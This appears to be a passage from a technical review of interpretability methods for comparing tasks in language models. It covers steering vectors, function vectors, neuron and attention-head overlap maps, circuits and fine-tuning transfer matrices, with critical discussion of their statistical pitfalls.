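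The averages also don't show that, on several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. This was partly because some datasets were easier to steer towards option A and others towards option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options when they extracted the vectors. Two tasks in a steering matrix could therefore look alike because of how their options are labelled.

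In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026), Nguyen, Cox and colleagues separated the effect of a steering vector's source from the effect of its target. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the cue. Each steering vector was the average activation from reasoning that mentioned the cue minus the average from reasoning that didn't. One source-by-target matrix covered four kinds of cue on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Another used the professor cue on GPQA, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BBH (varied reasoning puzzles).

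Steering worked reliably only in the largest of the three models, Gemma 3 12B. In that model, each dataset's own vector raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 0.26 on MMLU, 0.10 on BBH and 0.06 on GPQA. Vectors from other datasets had similar effects. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on the dataset it came from. For the four cues, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. In Qwen 3.5 9B, even vectors that had no effect on their own datasets worked on GPQA.

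The high correlations are partly an artefact. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effects of the transferred vector and the target's own vector against the same unsteered run, so any error in that run shifts both effects by the same amount. When they measured the two effects on different halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for cues. Smaller samples are noisier, which also lowers correlations. After a correction for this noise, both correlations were consistent with 1, although the estimate for cues was imprecise.

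Random disturbance can't easily explain the result on MMLU, because steering made the model mention the cue in 29% of answers where it hadn't before and stop mentioning it in only 3%. On GPQA the shares were 22% and 16%, so much of the change there could be random disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer separately for each setting, so some differences between datasets may be due to the choice of layer.

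This matrix has almost no pair effects, so it gives no reason to group some cues or datasets together. Every vector in it was for the same behaviour, so pair effects could be larger in a matrix for different skills.

Vectors for writing style transfer less uniformly. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that their strength changed markedly when they were moved to summarising and writing emails. More styles became weaker in summaries, which suggests that the target task affects a vector's strength, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. But the change also depended on the vector, since the tweet style became stronger while second-person narration transferred poorly.

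A steering vector fitted on one subject can also help with subjects that look quite different. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a vector fitted on mathematics that also helped four small models with logic questions and coding. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 4 to 9 percentage points on logic and by 2 to 3 on coding. Because mathematics was the only source, we can't tell from these results whether it shares a skill with logic and coding or whether the vector improves the model's reasoning on any problem.

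### Directions for questions and for tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether tasks that share a readable signal also share a direction that improves the answers. For each question, they computed a direction by taking the average of the activations that corrected the answer and subtracting half the average of those that did not. They then rotated only the activation at the last token of the direct-answer prompt to point along this direction, keeping its length unchanged.

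The resulting accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B was 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the model wrote about 19 tokens per question instead of 197. Turning the activation towards the average of the failed activations lowered accuracy from 46% to 9%.

The directions depend on the answer key, so some may just encode the answer, such as the word "True". But on GSM8K, Llama wrote about 39 tokens per question and worked through short steps, so the directions also seem able to start a calculation. When the researchers trained a model to predict a question's direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, accuracy did not improve.

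Steering with a task's average direction left mean accuracy across tasks at 46%, even on the questions used to compute that direction. Accuracy rose from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multi-step arithmetic, but fell from about 49% to 47% on average over the other 23 tasks. The gains may come from making the model write out its work rather than from anything specific to arithmetic.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a full steering matrix for Qwen 2.5 7B by applying each task's average direction to all the other tasks. Accuracy fell below the direct-answer level for 465 of the 600 pairs, and the mean change over all pairs was −13 points, although probes from the same tasks nearly always transferred better than chance. A signal that can be read across tasks therefore does not necessarily provide a direction that improves the answers.

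The losses were concentrated in a few columns. On questions about sports, ambiguous pronouns and three-object logic puzzles, directions from other tasks lowered accuracy by 30 to 34 points on average. This looks like an effect of the target task, but it may be partly due to the starting accuracy. Qwen answered 58% to 76% of these questions correctly without steering, so its accuracy could fall much further than on multi-step arithmetic, where it started at 2%.

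The choice of direction probably made the losses worse. For each question, the direction was the average rescuing activation minus only half of the average failed activation. In Qwen, these two averages had a cosine of 0.94. If they are about equally long, the direction has a cosine of about 0.95 with the rescuing average, so it contains much more than the difference between success and failure. Averaged over a task, it probably keeps whatever is typical of that task, such as the form of its answers, and turning another task's activation all the way towards it could disrupt the answer. Adding the plain difference of means would test more fairly whether the tasks share a way to improve.

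General directions also steered poorly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, and specific ones steered better. But both results cover only particular ways of building and applying a direction, so they don't rule out a shared direction that works.

### Vectors that carry a task

A language model can work out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it will probably continue with "dirty". Researchers call this in-context learning, and they can extract a vector from such a prompt and use it to make the model do the task without examples.

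*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises a method that Hendel and colleagues published in 2023. They took a vector directly from the activations that in-context examples produced and inserted it into another run, which partly restored the behaviour. They called it a task vector, but other researchers use that name for a difference between model weights, so "in-context task vector" is clearer.

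Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads, in four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of a task and average the output of each head at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled examples, such as "house → cold", insert one head's average output, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
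3. Repeat this over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, an older model with 448 heads, they kept 10.
4. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the function vector.

Adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences such as "When I think of the word x, it usually means".

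Function vectors had little effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that a vector specifies the task but does not contain the answer, which later layers compute. The same ten heads can therefore carry the instruction for both antonyms and capital cities even if the model computes the answers in unrelated ways. A matrix of function vectors also has to be interpreted differently. Adding the antonym vector to a question about capitals should make the model give an antonym, which would show that the vector works but not whether the two tasks share a skill.

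Grouping tasks by the angles between their function vectors can also sort them by prompt format rather than by the relation being tested. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, from open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, whereas vectors for different relations in the same type of prompt had a mean cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

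The prompt format also affected steering. In one example with the word "salty", the antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53. Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. In general, they steered less strongly than function vectors in the original format but more consistently across formats. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, so the heads that represented a relation most consistently across formats were mostly not the ones that most affected the answers.

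Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found much better transfer when only the wording changed. The study covered 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It moved each vector among eight templates for its task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?", for a total of 4,032 transfers. On the tasks where steering worked best, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points with a new template. All the templates were open-ended, which may explain the difference from the multiple-choice results of Opiełka and colleagues. The two studies also built their vectors differently.

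Nadaf found that the cosine between two steering vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in transfer once the average for each task was known. An earlier study of three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57 between cosine and transfer, but it came from differences between the tasks and vanished within each one. Pooling pairs from different tasks can therefore create a misleading relationship between cosine and transfer. Steering worked best on tasks where the model already did fairly well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model.

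Nadaf also found cases where steering worked although the answer was hard to read from the model's activations. An intermediate activation can be read by converting it into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the right answer was almost never among the ten most likely tokens at any layer, but steering with the function vector still made the model produce it. A small neural network probe could read the answer in five of those 10 combinations. A steering matrix can therefore reveal abilities that a probe matrix misses.

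A function vector that has little effect in a single model is poor evidence about the tasks. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors, in-context task vectors and another steering method on up to 36 models, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Two steering vectors can be orthogonal and still have the same effect. Suppose an activation has two numbers and later layers use only the first. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the first number by 1, so both change the model's output in the same way.

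Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this generally. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in output = αJv

where α is the strength, v is the steering vector and J is a matrix that describes how strongly each output score depends on each number in the activation. If some vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then

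J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

The vectors v and v + n therefore have the same effect, and n can be long enough to make the angle between them almost 90 degrees. A real model has far more output scores than numbers in an activation, so there may be no n with exactly zero effect. But the argument still holds if many directions have very little effect.

The experiments support the argument less well. Adding random orthogonal vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as politeness barely changed the results, but this would also happen if the steering vectors were much longer than 1. In another experiment, on sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from two extraction methods had a cosine similarity of −0.54 and nearly the same effect. Neither was compared with an unsteered model, so both may have had very little effect.

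Nguyen and colleagues give better evidence, because they compared steered runs with unsteered ones. They built vectors in four ways, two from differences of means and two by adjusting a vector until the model was likely to write a chosen text. On MMLU, all four raised mentions of the cue in Gemma 3 12B by 0.24 to 0.28. On GPQA, the cosines between the adjusted vectors and the difference-of-means vectors were at most 0.04 in absolute value. The effects on GPQA were small, so the evidence would be stronger if both measurements came from the same dataset.

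The angles between vectors from different datasets didn't predict whether steering would work either. In Gemma 3 12B, the BBH vector worked on MMLU although its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.33 to 0.46, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three datasets.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that seven ways of writing the prompts often gave vectors with different directions, though none worked clearly better than the others. Nadaf cites a more extreme result, in which more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors all caused the same behaviour.

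A single effective direction could hardly explain 800 such orthogonal vectors unless they were very long. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of orthogonal vectors sum to at most 1, so if all 800 cosines were equal, each would be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Each vector would then have to be at least 28 times as long as one pointing straight along the effective direction to push equally far along it. If the vectors are shorter than that, the model probably has several directions that lead to the same behaviour.

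A low cosine between the steering vectors of two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms. Angles are more useful within a single dataset. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions across training examples. To compare tasks, researchers could replace the cosine of u and v with the cosine of Ju and Jv, which ignores the parts of u and v that don't affect the output. But J changes from prompt to prompt, so they would have to average over many prompts from both tasks. Even then, two vectors with the same effect on the output might act through different neurons or attention heads.

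## Neurons and attention heads shared between tasks

Ablation, which means disabling chosen parts of a model, is a more direct test than probing of whether two tasks share a mechanism. Researchers can also list the most important parts for each task and compare the lists for every pair of tasks, which gives a matrix they can cluster like a transfer matrix. If probes transfer because tasks share mechanisms, the two matrices should show similar groups of tasks.

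### Attribution patching

Many of these lists come from attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much each neuron or attention head contributes to an answer. It needs a minimal pair, which is two inputs that are nearly identical but have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each pair, the researcher takes four steps:

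1. Run the model on both inputs and record the output of every neuron.
2. On the original input, subtract the model's score for "is" from its score for "are".
3. Calculate the gradient of this difference for every neuron, which is how much the difference would change per unit of change in the neuron's output. A single backward pass through the network gives all the gradients at once.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the change in its output between the two inputs:

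score = (output on the original − output on the alternative) × gradient

Suppose a neuron outputs 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.1. Its score is 0.15, so replacing its output for "keys" with its output for "key" should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.15. A neuron scores zero if it has no effect on the verb, even if it responds strongly to the plural, or if its output is the same for both inputs, however much it affects the model's output.

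The score is an estimate, because a neuron's effect isn't always proportional to the change in its output. Replacing each neuron's output in turn would measure the effects directly, but would take a separate run for each of the 2.3 million neurons in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used this method to map 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains that neuroscience links to separate networks in the human brain: language (such as making verbs agree with subjects), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels). Many of the tasks have no brain-imaging results of their own, so their assignment to a domain is a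 hypothesis.

For each task, they added up every neuron's scores over all the examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the lists are equally long, two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and about 6% if they are not. In every model, the overlap was at least 3.5 times as high within domains as across them.

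Even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict. In Llama 3.1 70B, each list has about 2,300 neurons, and these tasks shared about 150, whereas two random lists of that length would share two or three. Random lists are too weak a baseline, though, because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* addresses this for attention heads by also comparing the overlap with random sets drawn layer by layer.

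Hierarchical clustering of the overlap matrix recovered the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (identical groupings score 1, and random ones average 0). Han and colleagues set the number of groups to four in advance, so the result shows that the domains fit the data but not that four is the natural number of groups.

The ranking of task pairs by overlap was also similar across the six models, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.70. This means that if we pick two task pairs and two models at random, the same pair will overlap more in both models about 85% of the time. This consistency matters for forecasting, because a map that changed from model to model would be little help in predicting the next model's map.

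To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Han and colleagues ran the model on one task but replaced the outputs of the top neurons from another task with those the neurons would have had on the alternative version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain of the neurons | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within domain | Points lost in other domains |
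|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has the most influence on the average because it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If the four domains had equal weight, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

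The intervention removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen 2.5 32B, performance fell by 32.9 points within formal reasoning, but by only 6.2 when the same neurons were set to zero. The losses were still larger within domains than across them. These neurons therefore carry domain-specific information, but the model can usually do the tasks without them.

### Wording, format and the choice of pairs

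Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce the same groups. Han and colleagues checked this by building the map for GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-2 got both versions of a question right for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. The overlap between tasks was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. The reasoning domains therefore don't appear in every model that reads these prompts.

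This control is not decisive, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question. It may have barely detected the change in wording, whereas a large model could detect it and group the tasks by wording.

As a second control, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of their four similarity measures, which used a model that represents the meaning of sentences as vectors, reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.39. After they accounted for this measure, being in the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap, but only by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they accounted for the other three. Similarity in meaning doesn't explain the whole effect, but it is hard to separate from domain because physics questions are about objects and social questions are about people.

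Format is another possible cause of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new scenario, and three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. If those three social tasks overlap more with the seven physical tasks than with the other social tasks, format matters more than domain.

Some tasks are also nearly copies of each other. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks apply the same few operations to two or three numbers, written in digits or words. One of the code tasks mixes five patterns, including loops and conditions, which also have tasks of their own. These tasks should overlap under almost any theory of skills. Han and colleagues' finding that maths shares substantially more neurons with code than with physical reasoning is more informative. Arithmetic in digits also shares neurons with arithmetic in words, although the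 answers look different.

The method finds only neurons whose output changes between the two versions of a minimal pair, so the results depend on the choice of pairs. In three of the four logic tasks, the premises stay the same and the question changes from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" Neurons that help compute what follows from the premises could have the same output both times and score zero, while neurons that respond to the word "wrong" score highly. Changing a premise instead might produce a different list. The list can also miss neurons that act earlier in the prompt, because Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer.

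They also kept only the pairs on which the model got both versions right. A confidence signal that is equally strong on both versions cancels out, but it may be what a correctness probe detects. A neuron map and a map made from correctness probes can therefore disagree even if both are accurate.

### From individual neurons to whole blocks

The domains are much less distinct when the lists of neurons are longer. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them. With the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as high. Some of this fall is inevitable because longer lists overlap more by chance, but the interventions showed a similar pattern. In Qwen 2.5 32B, interfering with the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. The domains are therefore separated mostly by a small number of highly ranked neurons.

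It can disappear when researchers look at larger parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits, small sets of parts that account for a model's behaviour on a task. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. They built each circuit twice, once from attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and once from individual neurons. A part joined a task's circuit only if it was among the top 10% on at least half of that task's examples.

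For circuits made of attention heads and blocks, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. One block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both depend on it even if they use different neurons inside it.

Individual neurons have the opposite problem, because the important ones vary from one example to the next. For a typical model and task, the task's circuit contained 89% of the heads and blocks that mattered for each example, but only 4% of the neurons. This is a concern for Han and colleagues' map because they add up scores, so a neuron that matters a great deal on just a few examples can get onto a task's list. Such a list may mix several ways of solving the task.

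The circuit found for a task also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with a second method, and the circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% when both came from the first method. Combining lists from different methods in one map could therefore group tasks by method.

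*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) suggests a way to separate general neurons from task-specific ones. Some neurons were in the top 0.5% for all seven of its tasks, and removing them from each task's list left neurons that mattered mainly for one task. An overlap map could report the two kinds separately, because neurons shared by all tasks raise every overlap without showing which tasks are closely related.

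### Maps from attention heads and larger modules

The attention-head map in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, whose clearest division is between formal tasks and the rest, compares each head's activity on a task with its average over all tasks. The researchers also reported a finer division into five groups, because it was the most detailed one that stayed stable across all nine models:

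- Formal or structured tasks, such as matching brackets and logic puzzles
- Completing a short passage
- Reading comprehension
- Recalling facts
- Choosing between given answers

The last group contains two sets of science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), and PIQA (everyday physics). These tasks are more alike in format than in subject, but format can't fully explain the grouping, because OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice science test, was in the group for completing short passages.

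These profiles record activity without testing whether the heads affect the answers. A head that responds to a list of options would be active on all multiple-choice tasks, even if it contributed nothing to choosing the right option. In the same study, changes in the profiles did not predict which tasks the model did worse on when the researchers stored its weights less precisely.

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) split 570 questions into 3,402 smaller steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as retrieving information from the prompt, recalling knowledge or calculating. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the attention heads' outputs and ranked the heads by their contribution to its predictions. They then tested the top-ranked heads by suppressing them.

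In most cases, suppressing the heads linked to a function changed the model's answers much more than suppressing the same number of random heads. The evidence that the heads are specialised is mixed. In Qwen3 8B, 30% of recall answers stayed similar to the originals when the recall heads were suppressed, compared with 58% for the retrieval heads and 54% for random heads. But in Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing the retrieval heads disrupted recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads, with 33% and 38% of answers staying similar. The classifier may also have picked up on how the steps were worded. These results support the claim that the heads matter, but they do not establish a reliable map of eight functions.

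In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found no match between groups of skills and standard categories from cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition. They asked ChatGPT which skills questions from 174 datasets required, then pruned three related 7-billion-parameter models for each dataset to see which weight matrices kept the most weights. They linked skills to matrices by multiplying the table of skills for each dataset by the table of weights kept for each dataset.

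This method can't show much about how a model organises skills. Two skills that ChatGPT assigned to the same questions would receive similar links regardless of what was inside the model. Many tasks probably also share the same weight matrices, because whole matrices are such large parts. The researchers trained the matrices linked to particular skills and found no clear advantage over training random ones, so the links also had little practical value.

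### Several mechanisms within one task

All these maps treat a task as a single unit, but a model may solve different examples of a task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by making variants of four simple tasks. In one task, the model read a list of objects and the boxes they were in, such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and had to identify what a given box contained.

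They measured how much of the full model's preference for the right answer each circuit preserved. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object preserved 93% of this preference on new questions of the same kind, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. Among 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 cases, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

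A circuit can work on two tasks even if they don't share a mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition failed on the box task, and a circuit for the box task nearly failed on addition. But a circuit found on a mixture of both tasks preserved 92% of the preference on addition and 70% on the box task. Most of its connections each appeared in one of the separate circuits but not both, so it had largely merged two mechanisms.

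Rai and colleagues therefore clustered individual examples before finding a circuit for each cluster. They scored the connections between model parts on each example, reduced the scores to 20 dimensions and grouped examples with similar scores. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2, for instance, examples from two tasks formed seven clusters, some of them matching variants of a task.

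The method was less reliable within a single task. It largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, although the researchers had given it the number of variants. For the remaining pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

### Shared parts and shared computation

Circuits with few parts in common can do similar work, so overlap can understate how similar two mechanisms are. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for five tasks about grammar and word use with circuits for five tasks that needed reasoning or knowledge. The grammar circuits overlapped little with one another or with the other five circuits. Even so, they did better on other grammar tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks.

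Shared parts can also make two tasks look more similar than they are, because the same part can do different things in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models facts about which points in a network were connected, then asked about one of those facts. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they added a vector in an early layer that made the model answer about a different fact, without changing the prompt. The same attention heads then responded to the new fact and affected later heads differently. These heads may look up whichever fact the task requires. If so, sharing them is weak evidence that two tasks need the same skill.

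*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for a particular type of attention head. Related tasks shared many of these heads, but a shared head often produced different outputs on different tasks. When only the style of the prompt changed, 73% of the heads were the same, and they produced the same outputs. Comparing the outputs of shared parts would therefore make an overlap map more informative.

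### Why the maps show different groups

The number of groups in these maps is weak evidence of how many skills a model has. Han and colleagues chose four groups in advance. The attention-head study found that the groups were most distinct when there were two, but reported five to show more detail. Rai and colleagues found one or more groups per task because they clustered examples, which can reveal divisions within a task that a map of whole tasks cannot show.

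The grouping also depends on what each map measures. Both inputs in a minimal pair have the same format, so a neuron that responds only to format scores zero. Attention-head profiles compare whole tasks, so differences in format still affect them. This could explain why PIQA joined other multiple-choice tasks in the attention-head map, while physical reasoning formed its own group in the neuron map.

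Most of the results would fit a nested structure, in which large blocks serve nearly every task, some neurons serve a domain, and smaller sets serve one task or a few of its variants. In the box task, for example, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 60% to 76%, while those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 41%. But the studies used different tasks, models and methods, so nobody has yet shown all these levels in one model.

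The separation of formal tasks has the broadest support. It appears in both the neuron map and the attention-head map, and arithmetic also stands apart in Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe results. The evidence from model parts is weaker for the factual group found with correctness probes. The attention-head map has a fact-recall group, but that group contains only two tasks and is based on activity alone. Han and colleagues had no domain for factual recall, so their interventions can't test this group.

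A better check would be to apply probes and attribution patching to the same tasks in the same model, with each skill presented in several formats. The probes should distinguish the two versions of each minimal pair, such as singular and plural subjects, so that both methods test for the same information. If the two maps still differed, different labels could not be the reason.

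## Fine-tuning transfer, task vectors and model merging

Researchers can study how tasks are related by fine-tuning a model, or training a finished model further on a particular task. They can test whether training on task A changes the model's score on task B, or compare the weight changes from each task. If two tasks share a mechanism, training on one should often help with the other. But training on A may also help with B just by making the model's answers longer, and the weight changes for two tasks may combine well in one model because the tasks are unrelated.

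### Training on one task and testing on another

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets, one at a time, and tested each of the resulting models on ten test sets. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to add to them. These are some of their scores, in percent:

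| Trained on | GSM8K | Goat | Code | Flipkart | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 9.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| MetaMath (word problems) | 45.0 | 5.4 | 20.5 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Goat (arithmetic with large numbers) | 13.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| Magicoder (code) | 19.2 | 8.5 | 29.4 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| MNLI | 9.3 | 6.0 | 20.6 | 5.9 | 53.5 |
| Flipkart (product reviews) | 14.6 | 6.0 | 21.8 | 92.7 | 77.2 |
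| IMDB (film reviews) | 12.8 | 7.0 | 22.2 | 85.6 | 91.5 |

Training on code raised the GSM8K score by 9.4 points, but training on word problems lowered the code score by about 1 point, which is small enough to be chance. Training on arithmetic raised the GSM8K score by 3.6 points, less than the gain from product reviews (4.8) and close to the average gain from all eight datasets other than MetaMath (3.2). Most of the gain from arithmetic therefore looks like a target effect, an improvement that many kinds of fine-tuning bring. Krishna and colleagues suggest one possible cause, that models trained on reviews were less likely to stop before finishing a solution.

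They also used principal component analysis to look for a few traits behind the scores. The method finds weighted combinations of the columns that capture the most variation between the rows. The first four components captured about 75% of that variation, and the researchers named them reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and large-number arithmetic. The names fit loosely, since the reasoning component includes Flipkart reviews and the sentiment component includes a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

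The 75% figure is not evidence for four underlying traits. The table has only 11 rows (the nine fine-tuned models, the original and a smaller Llama model) and 10 columns. If a table of that size were filled with random numbers, its first four components would capture nearly 80% on average. The components also depend on how well each model did on its own task. For example, the two MNLI test sets have similar columns mainly because the model trained on MNLI did far better than the others on both.

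### Answer length and the mix of labels

Krishna and colleagues suggest that code helped more than arithmetic because of answer length. Fine-tuned models partly keep the answer length they were trained on, and the code answers are closer in length to worked maths solutions than the very short answers in Goat, the arithmetic dataset. But code also involves working through a problem in steps, so comparing these two datasets can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Training on the Goat problems with the working written out would be a better test.

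They tested the mix of labels more directly. In the original Flipkart data, 81% of the reviews are positive. When they raised the share of negative reviews to half and retrained the model, its score on IMDB fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, although the task had not changed. They suspect the model learned to call long reviews negative, because Flipkart's negative reviews tend to be longer.

The mix of labels also makes the Flipkart column misleading. If the test reviews have the same mix as the dataset, a model that called every review positive would score 81%. The model trained on film reviews scored 85.6%, and one trained to detect toxic text scored 83.9%, so neither needed to judge product reviews well. The model trained on MNLI scored 5.9%, close to the 4.9% it would get by always answering "neutral", one of MNLI's three labels. Scoring these tasks by AUROC would avoid this problem.

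In another experiment, a model trained on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong ratings did slightly better on Flipkart, IMDB and GSM8K than one trained on the right ratings. Both did worse than the original model on all three test sets. Since even the right ratings didn't help, the comparison doesn't show that the content of the training task hardly matters. The model trained on the right ratings also scored only 3.3% on GSM8K, against 13.0% in the main results, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.

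### Thirteen visual tasks at three model sizes

Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, built fine-tuning matrices for models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 VL, in versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 13 visual tasks such as counting objects and judging which of two points is closer. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided each change in accuracy by the room left for improvement:

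normalised gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before)/(100 − accuracy before)

A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 40% to 70% both give 0.5. Gains can't exceed 1, but losses can be much larger. A fall from 90% to 70% gives −2, so a few losses on easy tasks can dominate an average.

They then looked for groups of tasks in which training on any member helped with every other member. The largest groups had three or four tasks in the two smaller models and nine in the 32B model. Helpful transfer was stronger on average in larger models, while harmful transfer showed no consistent trend with model size.

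The group of nine tasks is weak evidence of a shared visual skill. The tasks include counting, matching art styles and judging depth, and they are grouped only by whether each effect is positive. A small improvement from almost any fine-tuning would be enough to group all nine. Practice with the answer format could cause such an improvement, because every task is multiple choice. Subtracting source and target effects, as for a steering matrix, would show whether any pairs in the group help each other more than expected.

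Some relationships between tasks reversed with model size. Locating objects and working out how a camera moved between two pictures helped each other in the 7B model but harmed each other in the 32B model. A map of one model may therefore be a poor guide to a larger model from the same family. The relationship among matching art styles, completing a jigsaw and judging visual similarity was more stable. Training on these three tasks changed the last layer's weights in the most similar ways in all three Qwen models, and the tasks also helped one another in LLaVA 1.5 13B, from another family. All three involve comparing several images, so they may share a skill or only a format.

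The amount of training ranged from 4,000 examples for one task to 250,000 for another. More training increased transfer in the 3B model, so some tasks may seem more influential only because the model trained on them for longer.

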